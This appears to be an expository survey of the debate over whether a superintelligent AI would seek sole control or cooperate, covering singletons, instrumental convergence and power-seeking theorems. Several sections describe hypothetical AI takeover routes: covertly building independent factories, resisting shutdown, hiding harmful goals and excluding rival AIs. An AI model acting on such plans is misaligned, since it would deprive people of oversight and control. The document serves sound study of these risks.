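# Whether a powerful AI would seek isolation and total control or cooperate with other agents

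## The question and the terms it needs

Much of the writing on the dangers of artificial intelligence assumes that an AI far more capable than people would take control and remove or shut out anyone who could interfere, including other AIs. The economist Henry Thompson (2025), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, calls this the conventional wisdom and disputes it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk organisation, hold a strong version of this view. The central claim of their book, according to Hiscott (2025) in *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Many who think this also think the loss would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) supports this point with a sentence from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's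 book *Superintelligence*, which says that an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

Others expect such an AI to trade, keep agreements or combine with other AIs, and some doubt that a single dominant AI would appear.

The disputed assumption combines three questions: whether the AI would want sole control, whether it could get it, and whether it would choose control over a deal if both were possible. These questions can have different answers. An AI might have only the desire for control, or only the means to take it. Even an AI with both might settle for an agreement because it would lose more by fighting than by sharing.

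The United States faced a version of this choice from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. It did not use them to rule the world, though whether it could have is open to argument. The article *Superintelligent takeover* in Dialogue Review recounts how the attempt at an agreed settlement collapsed when Stalin saw that the Western side could outvote him on the Security Council. It also reports Bostrom's view that an AI in such a position would lack many of the restraints people have, such as most people's unwillingness to stake everything they own on an even chance of doubling it.

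### Agents, goals and advantage

An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. People, organisations and AIs can all be agents. A superintelligence is an AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in almost every kind of thinking. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that outdoes even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, a definition Bostrom (2014) quotes in *Superintelligence*. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than itself, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. Bostrom's own definition, as reported in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), includes scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill.

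Some authors now use a stricter definition of superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes it as a system more capable than large organisations of people. This comparison is more useful for judging whether an AI could get control, because an AI that tried to seize power would face governments, armies and companies, and outthinking any one of their members might not be enough.

Capability is also distinct from agency. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, her notes on the fifth chapter of Bostrom's book, points out that the copies of an AI program could together outperform humanity without the program having a strategic advantage, because different parties might own the copies and direct them to different ends. The technology would then be very powerful, but there would be no single agent behind it that could take over.

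A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants only as a means. An AI whose final goal is to make paperclips wants zinc instrumentally. The instrumental goal that matters most here is power, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes, because according to the thesis of instrumental convergence, agents with very different final goals would all find it useful. A misaligned AI is one whose goals differ, perhaps only slightly, from those its makers or users intended. Thompson assumes an extreme case, in which the AI gives human welfare no weight, and much of the literature implicitly does the same.

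Misalignment and domination are separate. An AI that did exactly what a dictator asked would be aligned with its user and might well put the whole world under one ruler.

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. The EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that this lead is relative to everyone else's position, so a technology that would have let its holder conquer the world in the year 1000 might achieve little today. It adds that domination can be much harder than destruction, because a dominant power may also have to withstand every attack that others can mount, now or later. An AI that could destroy civilisation but would not survive doing so therefore has no decisive strategic advantage. This means that an AI unable to gain sole control could still cause a catastrophe.

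### Bostrom's singleton

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) supplied the usual term for a world under sole control. A singleton, a word borrowed from set theory, where it means a set with one member, is a world order with a "single decision-making agency at the highest level". That agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies lay within reach. Several singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

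Under this definition, a singleton need not be a machine. Bostrom's examples include a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship and a friendly superintelligent machine that nobody could threaten. He also counts a moral code that spreads everywhere because its followers favour one another, and even a civilisation whose members have all arrived at the same basic values. A singleton may contain many independent agents with conflicting aims, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might do so little that its inhabitants would rarely notice it. But a singleton could also be horrific, and LessWrong's *Singleton* entry says that one could obliterate the civilisation it takes over.

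Other writers have used "singleton" more narrowly. In *Paths to singleton*, it means a single superintelligent agent that controls everything. Readers can easily mistake Bostrom's broad sense for this narrow one, especially in his singleton hypothesis, which holds that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. Bostrom called this an open question, but thought the hypothesis "more likely true than not".

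Bostrom had several reasons to expect a singleton. Social units have tended to grow larger through history, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies, and if that trend continues it ends in a singleton. He expected some technologies to make central control easier, including better surveillance, reliable lie detection, mind control, faster communication and AI, though he thought widespread cryptography might make it harder. An agency with a decisive lead in AI or in molecular nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, could use that lead to stop others from catching up. People might also come to want a singleton because it could solve problems that rival powers cannot solve among themselves, such as arms races or a scramble to colonise space that uses up the resources at stake. A great disaster might speed up this change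 in opinion, as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and the United Nations, but Bostrom allowed that resistance might grow instead if people judged the risks of a singleton too high.

Of these reasons, the historical trend is the least able to support the conclusion on its own, because every large state so far has had rivals outside its borders, so there is no precedent for the last step from a few powers to one.

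The argument from a technological lead is the only one in which a single party overpowers the rest. The argument from shared problems leads to a singleton that people build by treaty or federation. Someone can therefore accept the hypothesis and still reject the idea that an AI would shut everyone out.

Sole control might also arise without anyone seeking it. *Paths to singleton* distinguishes three possible worlds: one where a singleton is infeasible, one where creating it takes extraordinary effort, and one where it is so easy that it happens even if nobody sets out to create it. In the third world, what the AI wants matters much less.

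Bostrom thought a singleton could be good or bad. His main worry was that a bad one would have no neighbours. When a single state ruins itself, its people can emigrate, other states can overtake it or intervene, and better-run societies offer a model for reform. A bad singleton would have none of these remedies and might last forever.

A unipolar outcome is a future shaped by one dominant AI, and a multipolar outcome is a future shaped by several. Writers use both terms loosely. LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* entry defines a multipolar outcome as one in which no single AI or agent takes over the world. In *Outcomes of the geopolitical singularity*, the dominant party in a unipolar outcome is a nation that holds a decisive strategic advantage and uses AI as its instrument.

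### Five cases

The dispute also depends on four notions that writers often confuse. Sole control is the position of Bostrom's singleton. Isolation means cutting off exchange with other agents and influence from them, whether or not one also rules them. Cooperation means acting together or making exchanges so that each party does better than it would alone or in conflict. A relationship is a lasting interaction in which each party's conduct depends on who the other is and how it has behaved.

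| Case | Sole control | Isolation | Cooperation | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A democratic world government | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI that withdraws and rules nobody | No | At the end, perhaps | Before it leaves | Fades |
| An autocrat that lives off its subjects | Yes | No | Doubtful | Thin |
| Two AIs under an enforced treaty | Depends on the enforcement | Not from each other | Yes | Depends on the enforcement |
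| Several AIs merged into one | If no rival remains | Possibly from outsiders | In reaching the merger | Ends if the parties disappear |

Total control does not require isolation. A world government, for example, has no rival at the top, but its citizens constantly influence it through votes and argument, and they keep or dismiss officials based on their record. They also gain benefits that separate states find hard to give each other, such as an end to arms races.

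The reverse case is an AI that withdraws. Potapov (2026), in *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off-Earth Autonomy*, imagines a system that builds its own industry away from Earth, with Mars as the worked example. At first it depends on Earth for precision components and spare parts, so it has good reason to stay on good terms with people. As it makes more of what it needs itself, people lose the ability to shut it down, without it ever having to conquer them. Potapov thinks this is nearly feasible over several decades to a century. The AI would end up with enormous power but rule nobody. It could still talk and trade with others, so it need not be isolated. If it stayed within reach of Earth, no government on Earth could be a singleton by Bostrom's definition either.

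The autocrat comes from Thompson, who asks what a superintelligence would do if it had no rivals, people had nowhere to flee, and it cared nothing for their welfare. He answers that a patient one would take only part of what people produce, because taking more would shrink what it could take later. This AI has sole control but is far from isolated, since it lives on its subjects' work and has to adjust to how much they produce. Cooperation would have to leave them better off than both outright plunder and being left alone. They do better than under plunder but may do much worse than if the AI left them alone, so the arrangement may not count as cooperation. The relationship is also thin, because the autocrat attends to output and any equally productive population would serve it as well. An AI might therefore need other agents without caring which ones they are.

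Whether the two AIs form a singleton depends on how their treaty is enforced. The enforcement has to solve a commitment problem, which is a failure to agree because one side cannot make its promise about the future believable. If each AI watches the other and can retaliate, there are two powers at the top, so the outcome is multipolar and each has to care about the other's record. If they instead build a mechanism that neither can escape and that settles every major question for both, the world has one decision-making agency at the highest level and is a singleton, even though it contains two AIs. Each AI's past conduct then matters less, because the mechanism would catch cheating regardless of the cheater's history.

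This case also shows that "isolation" has to specify whom the AI is isolated from. The two AIs could deal with each other constantly while having nothing to do with people. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the reasoning behind opposed opinions on AI risk, includes a similar idea among the optimistic arguments, which is that once AIs understand human life, they may lose interest in it and turn to one another. Whether that is reassuring depends on what the AIs do with the resources people need to live.

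Merging means that several AIs replace themselves with, or bind themselves to, one agent that pursues an agreed mix of their goals. If the new agent has no rival, it is a singleton produced by cooperation. The original AIs persist as members of the new agent if they only bound themselves to it, but if they replaced themselves, no separate parties remain to cooperate or have a relationship. For people who had no part in the bargain, the result could be as bad as conquest by a single machine, so evidence that AIs cooperate well with each other does not by itself count against the fear of total control.

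### How the dispute developed

In his 2005 paper, Bostrom wrote up informal remarks he had published in 2002. In 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued at length over whether one AI project could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world, an exchange usually called the Foom debate. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* joined the two topics in 2014. According to Grace's summary of the fifth chapter, Bostrom considers whether a single project will gain a decisive strategic advantage and whether it will use that advantage to form a singleton, and he thinks a superintelligence is more likely than a human group to form one. Grace included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano with her summary, and remarked that few people believed a single project would get to dictate the future.

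The argument revived in 2025 and 2026, with new contributions attacking different parts of the assumption. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) disputes the AI's motives. It argues that an advanced AI would conclude that cooperation among many separate minds served it better than supremacy, since rigid control from the top creates pressure to overturn that control. Potapov accepts that the AI would want power but denies that it would need to take the Earth to get it. Thompson accepts that the AI would have overwhelming strength but disputes how it would use that strength.

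In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) reject the starting point of one titanic mind as "almost certainly wrong". They expect intelligence to grow as a city does, through interactions among billions of people and AI agents. Their main support is an analogy with earlier leaps in intelligence, such as language and writing, which they attribute to new forms of social organisation rather than better individual brains. The analogy is more relevant to how capable systems will arise than to who ends up in charge, because a city can have a single government, and a society of a trillion AI agents could still be a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

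A pessimistic argument from the same period does not assume that AI systems want control. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026), in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, observe that developers train and test AI systems against a world that does not react to them. They use "cooperation" more broadly than the sense above, to mean the process by which a whole society settles on good stable arrangements and avoids bad ones, which can include competition. In their opening example, rival AI booking systems learn to make phantom restaurant reservations for their users, the restaurants' AIs respond by overbooking, and fully booked restaurants end up with empty tables. This happens even though each system does what its designers asked and none seeks control.

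## Whether power serves almost any goal

The usual reason for expecting an AI to want control is that control is a means to most goals. Being alive, informed and well funded generally helps a person do whatever they are trying to do, and the same ought to hold for a machine. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro made this argument in two 2008 papers. He expected advanced AI systems to have several "basic drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless someone works to counteract them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, kept the idea but disliked the word "drive" because it sounds like an urge. He noted that nobody would say people have a drive to fill out tax returns, even though filing them serves most of a taxpayer's goals by averting trouble.

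Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis holds that some things would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across many goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He named five: survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent with a goal about the future can usually do more to achieve it if it survives. It also has reason to keep that goal unchanged, because otherwise its later self would work toward something else. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the early papers contain little explicit discussion of power. Later writers used power as the general term for these aims, since an agent with more resources or better information can do more of whatever it wants.

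The thesis applies even to agents with modest goals. Bostrom's example is an AI that wants to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification. Each check adds less than the one before, but an agent that maximises expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability) continues as long as no other action has a higher expected utility. As Bostrom states, the example depends on the agent losing nothing it cares about by acquiring the resources. An AI with a slight preference for leaving things as they are would eventually stop checking.

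Bostrom attached other qualifications to the thesis. An agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little use for more intelligence of its own, and an agent that wants others to trust its promises may choose to rewrite its final goals. He also wrote that if an AI might face other AIs of similar power, strategic considerations complicate the argument in ways that nobody yet fully understood. Some philosophers have since questioned particular steps. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that the thesis needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts imply any danger.

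### From useful to catastrophic

Bostrom's thesis moves in one sentence from what would help an agent to what agents will do. The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, splits it at that point and adds a stronger claim:

- *Goal Realization*: some things, power among them, would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, and this holds for many goals in many situations.
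- *Goal Pursuit*: many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: they would be likely to go so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose its power.

Thorstad is referring to an argument by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith that misaligned AIs are much easier to build than aligned ones, that some of them seek power over people, and that this ends with all of humanity disempowered. That conclusion follows only if these AIs want much more than a few extra options.

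An agent can find something useful and still not pursue it. Gallow gives himself as an example in *Instrumental Divergence*. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might well fail. People sometimes answer that such drawbacks would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow replies that a drawback is something an agent does not want, so anyone who gives this answer is already assuming something about the superintelligence's desires. His reply is fair for drawbacks such as lost leisure, but less convincing for the risk of failure, which falls as an agent's ability rises, whatever its goals.

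Thorstad says that money would serve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Very few people seek total control over humanity, and he thinks this is partly because most find it unappealing.

### A theorem about switching off

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to formalize the argument mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They describe the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of where each action leads. A reward function gives every state a number. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and the optimal policy is the one that collects the most reward over time. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards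 count.

For example, suppose an agent can either switch itself off permanently or move to a hub, from which it can enter one of three rooms, A, B or C, and stay there. The four end states (off, A, B and C) have independent random rewards drawn from the same distribution. An agent that cares about its average reward over the long run will choose the end state with the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the highest, so switching off is best in a quarter of cases and moving to the hub is best in the rest. The agent therefore usually avoids shutdown, although the set-up gives it no preference for staying on.

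Turner and his co-authors get such results without assuming random rewards. Any four different numbers, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. Whenever off has the highest number, swapping it with room A's number gives an assignment that favours the hub. No two of these swaps give the same assignment, so at least half of the 24 favour the hub. The theorem generalises this swap to show that, under certain conditions, agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in a larger set of long-run destinations rather than a smaller one, where "larger" means that the set contains a relabelled copy of the smaller one.

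In the example, off can also swap numbers with B or C, which brings the count to 18 of the 24 arrangements. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), prove the same bound of three quarters for a toy environment with four such end states. They suggest that in the video game Pac-Man, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make dying immediately the best choice.

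The 2019 paper also defines power. The power of a state is the agent's average ability, starting from there, to collect reward under many different reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent can collect from state s onwards, and R(s) is the reward for already being in s, which the agent can no longer influence. E is the average over reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite for very patient agents. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. The hub has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

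The three-in-four result depends on the agent's patience. An agent with γ near 0 considers only the next state, so it compares the reward for being off with the reward for standing in the hub, and either is equally likely to be higher. Turner and colleagues also construct an environment in which gaining power is not the best choice under most reward functions. This can happen because power is an average across goals, so a few goals that benefit greatly from extra options can raise it even when most goals don't benefit.

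### What the theorem leaves out

The proof covers optimal policies in finite worlds. Real agents see only part of their surroundings, and the policies they learn are rarely optimal. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to carry over to such agents, and a chapter of Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

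A larger gap concerns where goals come from. Counting arrangements of rewards treats each one as equally likely, but Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some are likelier than others, since designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Thorstad argues that an agent acts on the values it has, and that rearrangements of those values matter only if it could easily have ended up with them. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and he does not think he could easily have had those values reversed. Training also selects an AI's goals, well or badly, so the shutdown example gives no reason to predict that three in four trained agents would resist shutdown. The example does rebut the criticism that the whole worry comes from assuming machines are like us, because the tendency in the model comes from the structure of the choices.

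Thorstad also shows that the theorem's conclusion depends heavily on how a modeller counts states. He replaces the single off state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. By the theorem's reasoning, most reward functions now favour Dreamland. In the example above, four sleeping states in place of one would be enough, since four of the seven end states would then involve going to sleep.

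If that is right, the danger is easy to fix. More plausibly, a sophisticated agent would see the sleeping states as much the same and value them about equally, but then their rewards are not independent and the counting argument fails. The agent might also see rooms A, B and C as much the same. The figure of three quarters in the example may therefore depend as much on how somebody drew the diagram as on the agent.

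The model also contains no one who responds to what the agent does. If people would lock rooms A and B against an agent that had ignored an order to switch off, the hub would lead only to C, and the odds would drop to even. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power means disempowering someone else. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in their sense to save the whales.

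### When options have no ranking

Tarsney leaves out the reward formalism and considers any agent that maximises expected utility in a branching series of choices and chance events. Each plan gives the agent a lottery, meaning a probability for each final outcome. The agent has more power when it can reach a wider range of lotteries. Tarsney then imagines an agent with randomly generated goals. It is no more likely to value one outcome than another, any pattern of values is possible, and it is not indifferent to everything. How often such an agent chooses the one of two options that gives it more power depends on how "wider" is defined.

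| What the more powerful option offers | How an agent with random goals chooses |
|---|---|
| Every lottery the other option offers, and more | Probably takes it |
| Every lottery the other option offers, with room to shift the odds in every direction | Almost certainly takes it |
| A wider range, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Takes it at least as often as the other, sometimes no more often |
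| A range wider in every direction, but only after relabelling the outcomes | Probably takes it |

Survival usually meets at least the condition in the top row. A living agent can generally do nothing and get the same outcome that would have followed its death, and it also has other options. Free information also never narrows the range of outcomes an agent can reach, since the agent can always ignore it.

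Most real choices, though, open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can reliably predict what agents with unknown goals will prefer. His proof uses a choice between two options that affect the odds of four outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, with 1/6 for each of the rest. Suppose an agent values three of the outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0. Its expected value is 1 if it rules out the fourth outcome, but 5/6 if it boosts one of the others. An agent that values only one outcome, also at 1, expects 1/3 from the first option and 1/2 from the second. Which option is more powerful depends on how many of the outcomes satisfy the agent, so an observer who does not know its goals cannot tell.

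Instrumental convergence predicts more about an agent that is close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. Whatever an agent wants, no other position serves it better, and Tarsney argues that nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might accept large losses or risks to get there, unless the alternative was already very good. Instrumental convergence predicts much less in a world of many powers, where even the strongest cannot get close to absolute power and trying to is dangerous. A forecast of what an AI will want therefore depends partly on how much power it could gain. Evidence that it would live among equals weakens the case that it would try to take over, as well as the case that it would succeed.

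Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have random goals. Their makers might train them to dislike power, for instance, whereas someone who knows nothing about an agent's goals has no reason to think it more likely to dislike power than to like it. But he thinks the exact probabilities don't matter much, since a 50% chance that the first superintelligence would seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

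### What random desires favour

Gallow also starts from random desires but finds much less support for the idea that power serves almost any goal. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia. In a one-off choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are. With three or more acts, and some further assumptions about how her desires vary, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain result is simply how much Sia likes or dislikes that result. If an act is equally likely to lead to any of four results, its value is the average of four independent desires. That average varies only half as much, so the act is less often the best or worst option. The bias can be mild. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia chooses the three acts with probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

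When Sia faces a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is also biased towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that give her more choices later. He finds no bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. If Sia is very disruptive, her survival may even leave more to chance than her destruction would.

The hub in the worked example gives the agent more choices later, so Gallow's results are compatible with a tendency like the one Turner and colleagues found there. The harder disagreement is about how finely to describe an outcome. Gallow lets Sia care about how a result comes about as well as the result itself. If she wants to calculate digits of pi, she might prefer not to stop to take humanity apart for materials. When outcomes include how they came about, nothing she could get after one act is exactly what she could get after another. One option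 then never includes everything another offers, so Tarsney's simplest notion of power can't rank them. An AI that cared only about the final number of paperclips would be closer to Tarsney's picture, but Gallow's might fit better if training had rewarded and punished what the AI did along the way.

Even an AI that prefers to keep its options open need not disempower humans. Thorstad cites Gallow's argument that doing so might close off options, because it would leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

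### Several goals and bad training

Thorstad's bank robbery example shows that an agent can want money and still refuse to rob a bank for it. Thorstad refuses because some of his goals concern other people and matter enough to him. Having several goals does not restrain an agent by itself. If an AI wanted digits of pi, large prime numbers and tidy records, none of those goals would give it a reason to leave people in charge. His objection therefore works only for AIs that also give enough weight to goals concerning other people.

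How much weight an agent must give to people before it leaves their resources alone depends on what it could gain by taking them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares studied this in a 2015 model, which Thorstad examines in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). In the model, an agent moves resources between regions of the universe and adds up how much it values the state of each region. Suppose it values the Earth's best condition 10 units more than its worst. If it can easily strip the Earth of resources and use them to gain more than 10 units elsewhere, its best plan will use them, even though it cares about the Earth. A more capable agent can gain more from the same resources without giving any more weight to people.

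Thorstad answers that designers choose the weights and could give the Earth a large one. They could also cap the value of any gain, make the agent averse to risk, or forbid certain trades. No gain elsewhere can outweigh a firm prohibition, but the prohibition helps only if training can reliably instil it.

Training may not be so reliable, because developers often reward a stand-in for what they want, and an AI can learn a goal in training that leads it astray in new surroundings. Thorstad gives examples of both. One agent was rewarded for having few dry tomatoes in view, so it put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Another, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

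Thorstad accepts that AIs will probably be misaligned to some degree, but even an AI that slightly overvalued green tea would count as misaligned. Catastrophe requires an AI that gives far too little weight to the disempowerment of humanity, or one that values some other achievement so highly that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad thinks the known failures fall far short of this, and many involve very simple systems. A language model trained on text from nearly every area of human knowledge can explain why hoarding keys would be a mistake. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave moral reasons.

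The exchange is good evidence that the model understood the objection, but weaker evidence about its motives. A system can describe a value correctly without acting on it, and Thorstad notes that an AI with harmful goals would have reason to hide them. Equally, a badly trained agent might sacrifice everything else for power, but this does not show that training usually goes that badly. Thorstad claims only that the leading arguments do not establish Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, and he seems to be right. That is far from showing that the danger is small, since a single badly trained AI with a real chance of near-absolute power could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

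Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare such AIs to nation-states, which seek power without destroying every competitor. A state may hold back because it cares at least modestly about the people in other states, or because its competitors can retaliate. But an AI much stronger than everyone else would have little reason to fear retaliation.

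## From wanting power to wanting all of it

An AI could want a great deal of power and still leave most of the world to others. The argument that it would want sole control therefore adds four premises to instrumental convergence:

- Other agents use resources that the AI could use for its own goals.
- Other agents may attack the AI, switch it off or build a rival to it.
- For a much stronger agent, removing them would be cheap.
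- The AI always gains from having more.

If all four hold, the AI has something to gain from getting rid of everyone else and little to lose.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom concluded that existential catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. *Instrumental Convergence?*, a draft by Gallow, traces this conclusion to two theses, instrumental convergence and orthogonality. The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any final goal can go with any level of intelligence, so a superintelligence is unlikely to want what people want. In Bostrom's view, even an AI that only wanted to calculate the digits of pi would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources. Pi has no last digit, so the AI could always use more matter to compute with.

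Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller version in *Instrumental Convergence*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI they imagine does not hate people. It cares about perhaps millions of strange things, and happy, free human beings are not the best means to any of them. It would like to share the future with as few other superintelligences as possible, ideally none, because having the universe to itself leaves more resources for any preference that isn't "fundamentally satiable". It also favours plans in which other agents make few important decisions, because such plans are more likely to work. Much of the dispute depends on the qualification about satiable preferences.

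### Resources in other hands

Two agents can get in each other's way without wanting opposite things. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, imagines one person who wants all things to be red and another who wants all things to be cubes. Both could be happy in a world of red cubes, but they are probably at odds if either project might fail for lack of energy. Grace thinks this is a fair account of agents that maximise a utility function. But she objects that writers on AI risk seem to treat control as zero-sum, so that one agent's gain must be another's loss.

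In *Instrumental convergence* and earlier posts in the same series, Edouard Harris and Simon Suo (2022) looked for this sort of conflict by simulating a human and an AI as two agents on a grid of nine squares. Each agent has its own random reward for each of the 81 joint positions. The simulated human first learns its best policies while the AI moves at random. The AI then learns its best responses to those policies, which the human can no longer change. This advantage represents a machine that learns much faster than people do. Harris and Suo measured each agent's power in a position much as Turner and colleagues had, by averaging over many possible goals.

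When the two agents' rewards were unrelated, the human had more power with the AI in a corner, where the AI had the fewest moves, than with the AI in the centre. Over all 81 positions, the correlation between the two agents' power was about −0.5, so positions that were good for one tended to be bad for the other. The correlation between their rewards had to reach about 0.2 before this conflict disappeared on average, though that figure depends heavily on how the experimenters blended shared and separate goals. When the rewards were identical, the human did slightly better with the AI in the centre and the human in a corner than with their places swapped. An agent can therefore have good reason to leave decisions to another agent that wants the same things.

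Harris, in *Summary of the sequence*, calls the results direct experimental evidence for instrumental convergence, at least in the settings studied. They are weaker evidence that an AI would want to remove people. The set-up gave each agent preferences about the other's position, because each agent's rewards depended on where both stood. The two could share a square and could not block each other, so agents that cared only about their own position would have had nothing to compete for. More importantly, the AI's power hardly varied with the human's position, apparently because the AI could exploit the human's fixed policy almost perfectly. The AI therefore had little reason to confine the simulated human, even though the human had a reason to want the AI confined. A human who could adapt would have mattered more to the AI, as a threat or a partner.

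### Rivals and the pressure to act early

An AI that had no use for more resources might still seek total control because it feared rivals. Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to worry that people will build another superintelligence, which might destroy it or force it to share the universe. Because people decide when that happens, a young AI might act before it is ready. It could end the danger by permanently taking away humanity's ability to build powerful AIs, or by becoming so strong that no later AI could even inconvenience it. Yudkowsky and Soares allow that the second option may be impossible if defending against some attacks always takes significant resources.

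An AI could guard against this danger without taking everything. To stop people from building rivals, it would need control over advanced chips and AI research, and probably over the weapons people could use to win that control back. It could leave the rest of human life alone, like the machine singleton Bostrom describes, which the people living under it rarely notice. That would still be sole control in Bostrom's sense. The claim that the AI would also take the land and energy people need rests on the premise about resources.

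Some people hope that several superintelligences would keep each other in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a coalition of AIs would have the same motive as a single AI to keep newcomers out. Its members would already have agreed how to divide what they could reach, and admitting a newcomer would mean renegotiating for smaller shares. If so, a group of powerful AIs could shut out people, and any AI people built later, as completely as a single AI could.

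*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, a post on the EA Forum, is more hopeful about power-seeking agents with conflicting goals. It argues, with examples from nature, that such agents overwhelmingly settle into mutual benefit, avoidance of conflict or indifference, and that there is no reason to expect different odds between humans and AI. But the agents in its examples are each powerful, whereas the argument for sole control concerns an AI far stronger than everyone else, so the pattern is better evidence about a world of several well-matched AIs. The examples from nature are also a biased sample, because we can no longer observe species that such contests wiped out.

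### What removal would cost

Grace remarks that taking over the universe would help with her own goals, including finding romance, if it took no effort. In practice it would take so many resources and be so difficult that she never considers it. She accepts that it would probably be easier for an AI, but she thinks the usual arguments don't settle whether it would be easy enough to be the best way to achieve most goals. As an example, she imagines superintelligent systems that try to raise Amazon's market share, mostly within the law. People end up buying far more from Amazon than they perhaps should, but killing everyone never looks like the best way to sell more.

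An AI that relied on the human economy would also lose power by removing the people who run it. Grace compares a genius in the Stone Age, who might struggle all day to fetch a pot of water, with an average person in modern America, who can get drinks from across the oceans. Most of the American's power comes from knowledge and work that other people have built up and shared.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer with a scenario in which an AI first hires people for small, separate tasks that arouse no suspicion, and through them builds supply chains and factories that it alone controls. It would take away people's power to interfere only when it could manage without them. Removing them might then take little effort, but the total effort includes the preparation. They also say that an AI would prefer a plan that takes a week to one that takes a century, because less can go wrong. The longer it needs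 to become independent, the more chances people have to catch it and the more attractive an agreement with them is in the meantime.

Fighting also uses up resources on both sides. In a talk summarised by Self-Aware Systems (2009), Omohundro described two entities in conflict that each make their structure and behaviour as complex as possible, forcing the other to waste resources on sensing and modelling them. He called this "Mutually Assured Distraction" and thought it would give both sides a reason to seek peace. He also suggested that a weaker entity might survive beside a stronger one, because setting a hard problem can take much less effort than solving it. This rests on a conjecture that most computer scientists believe but nobody has proved. The idea suits a contest between two AIs better than one between an AI and people, because a superintelligence could cut off a city's electricity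 without solving any problem its inhabitants had set.

### A certain share or a gamble on everything

An attempt to remove rivals can also fail, and an AI that fails may lose everything it has. In *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks*, Shulman (2010) argues that the drives Omohundro described are therefore less threatening when an AI could plausibly, but not confidently, threaten humanity. A weaker AI is less likely to win, so it also has less motive to fight when it could cooperate. The choice depends on how much the AI expects from cooperation compared with what it would get from a successful attack and from a failed one.

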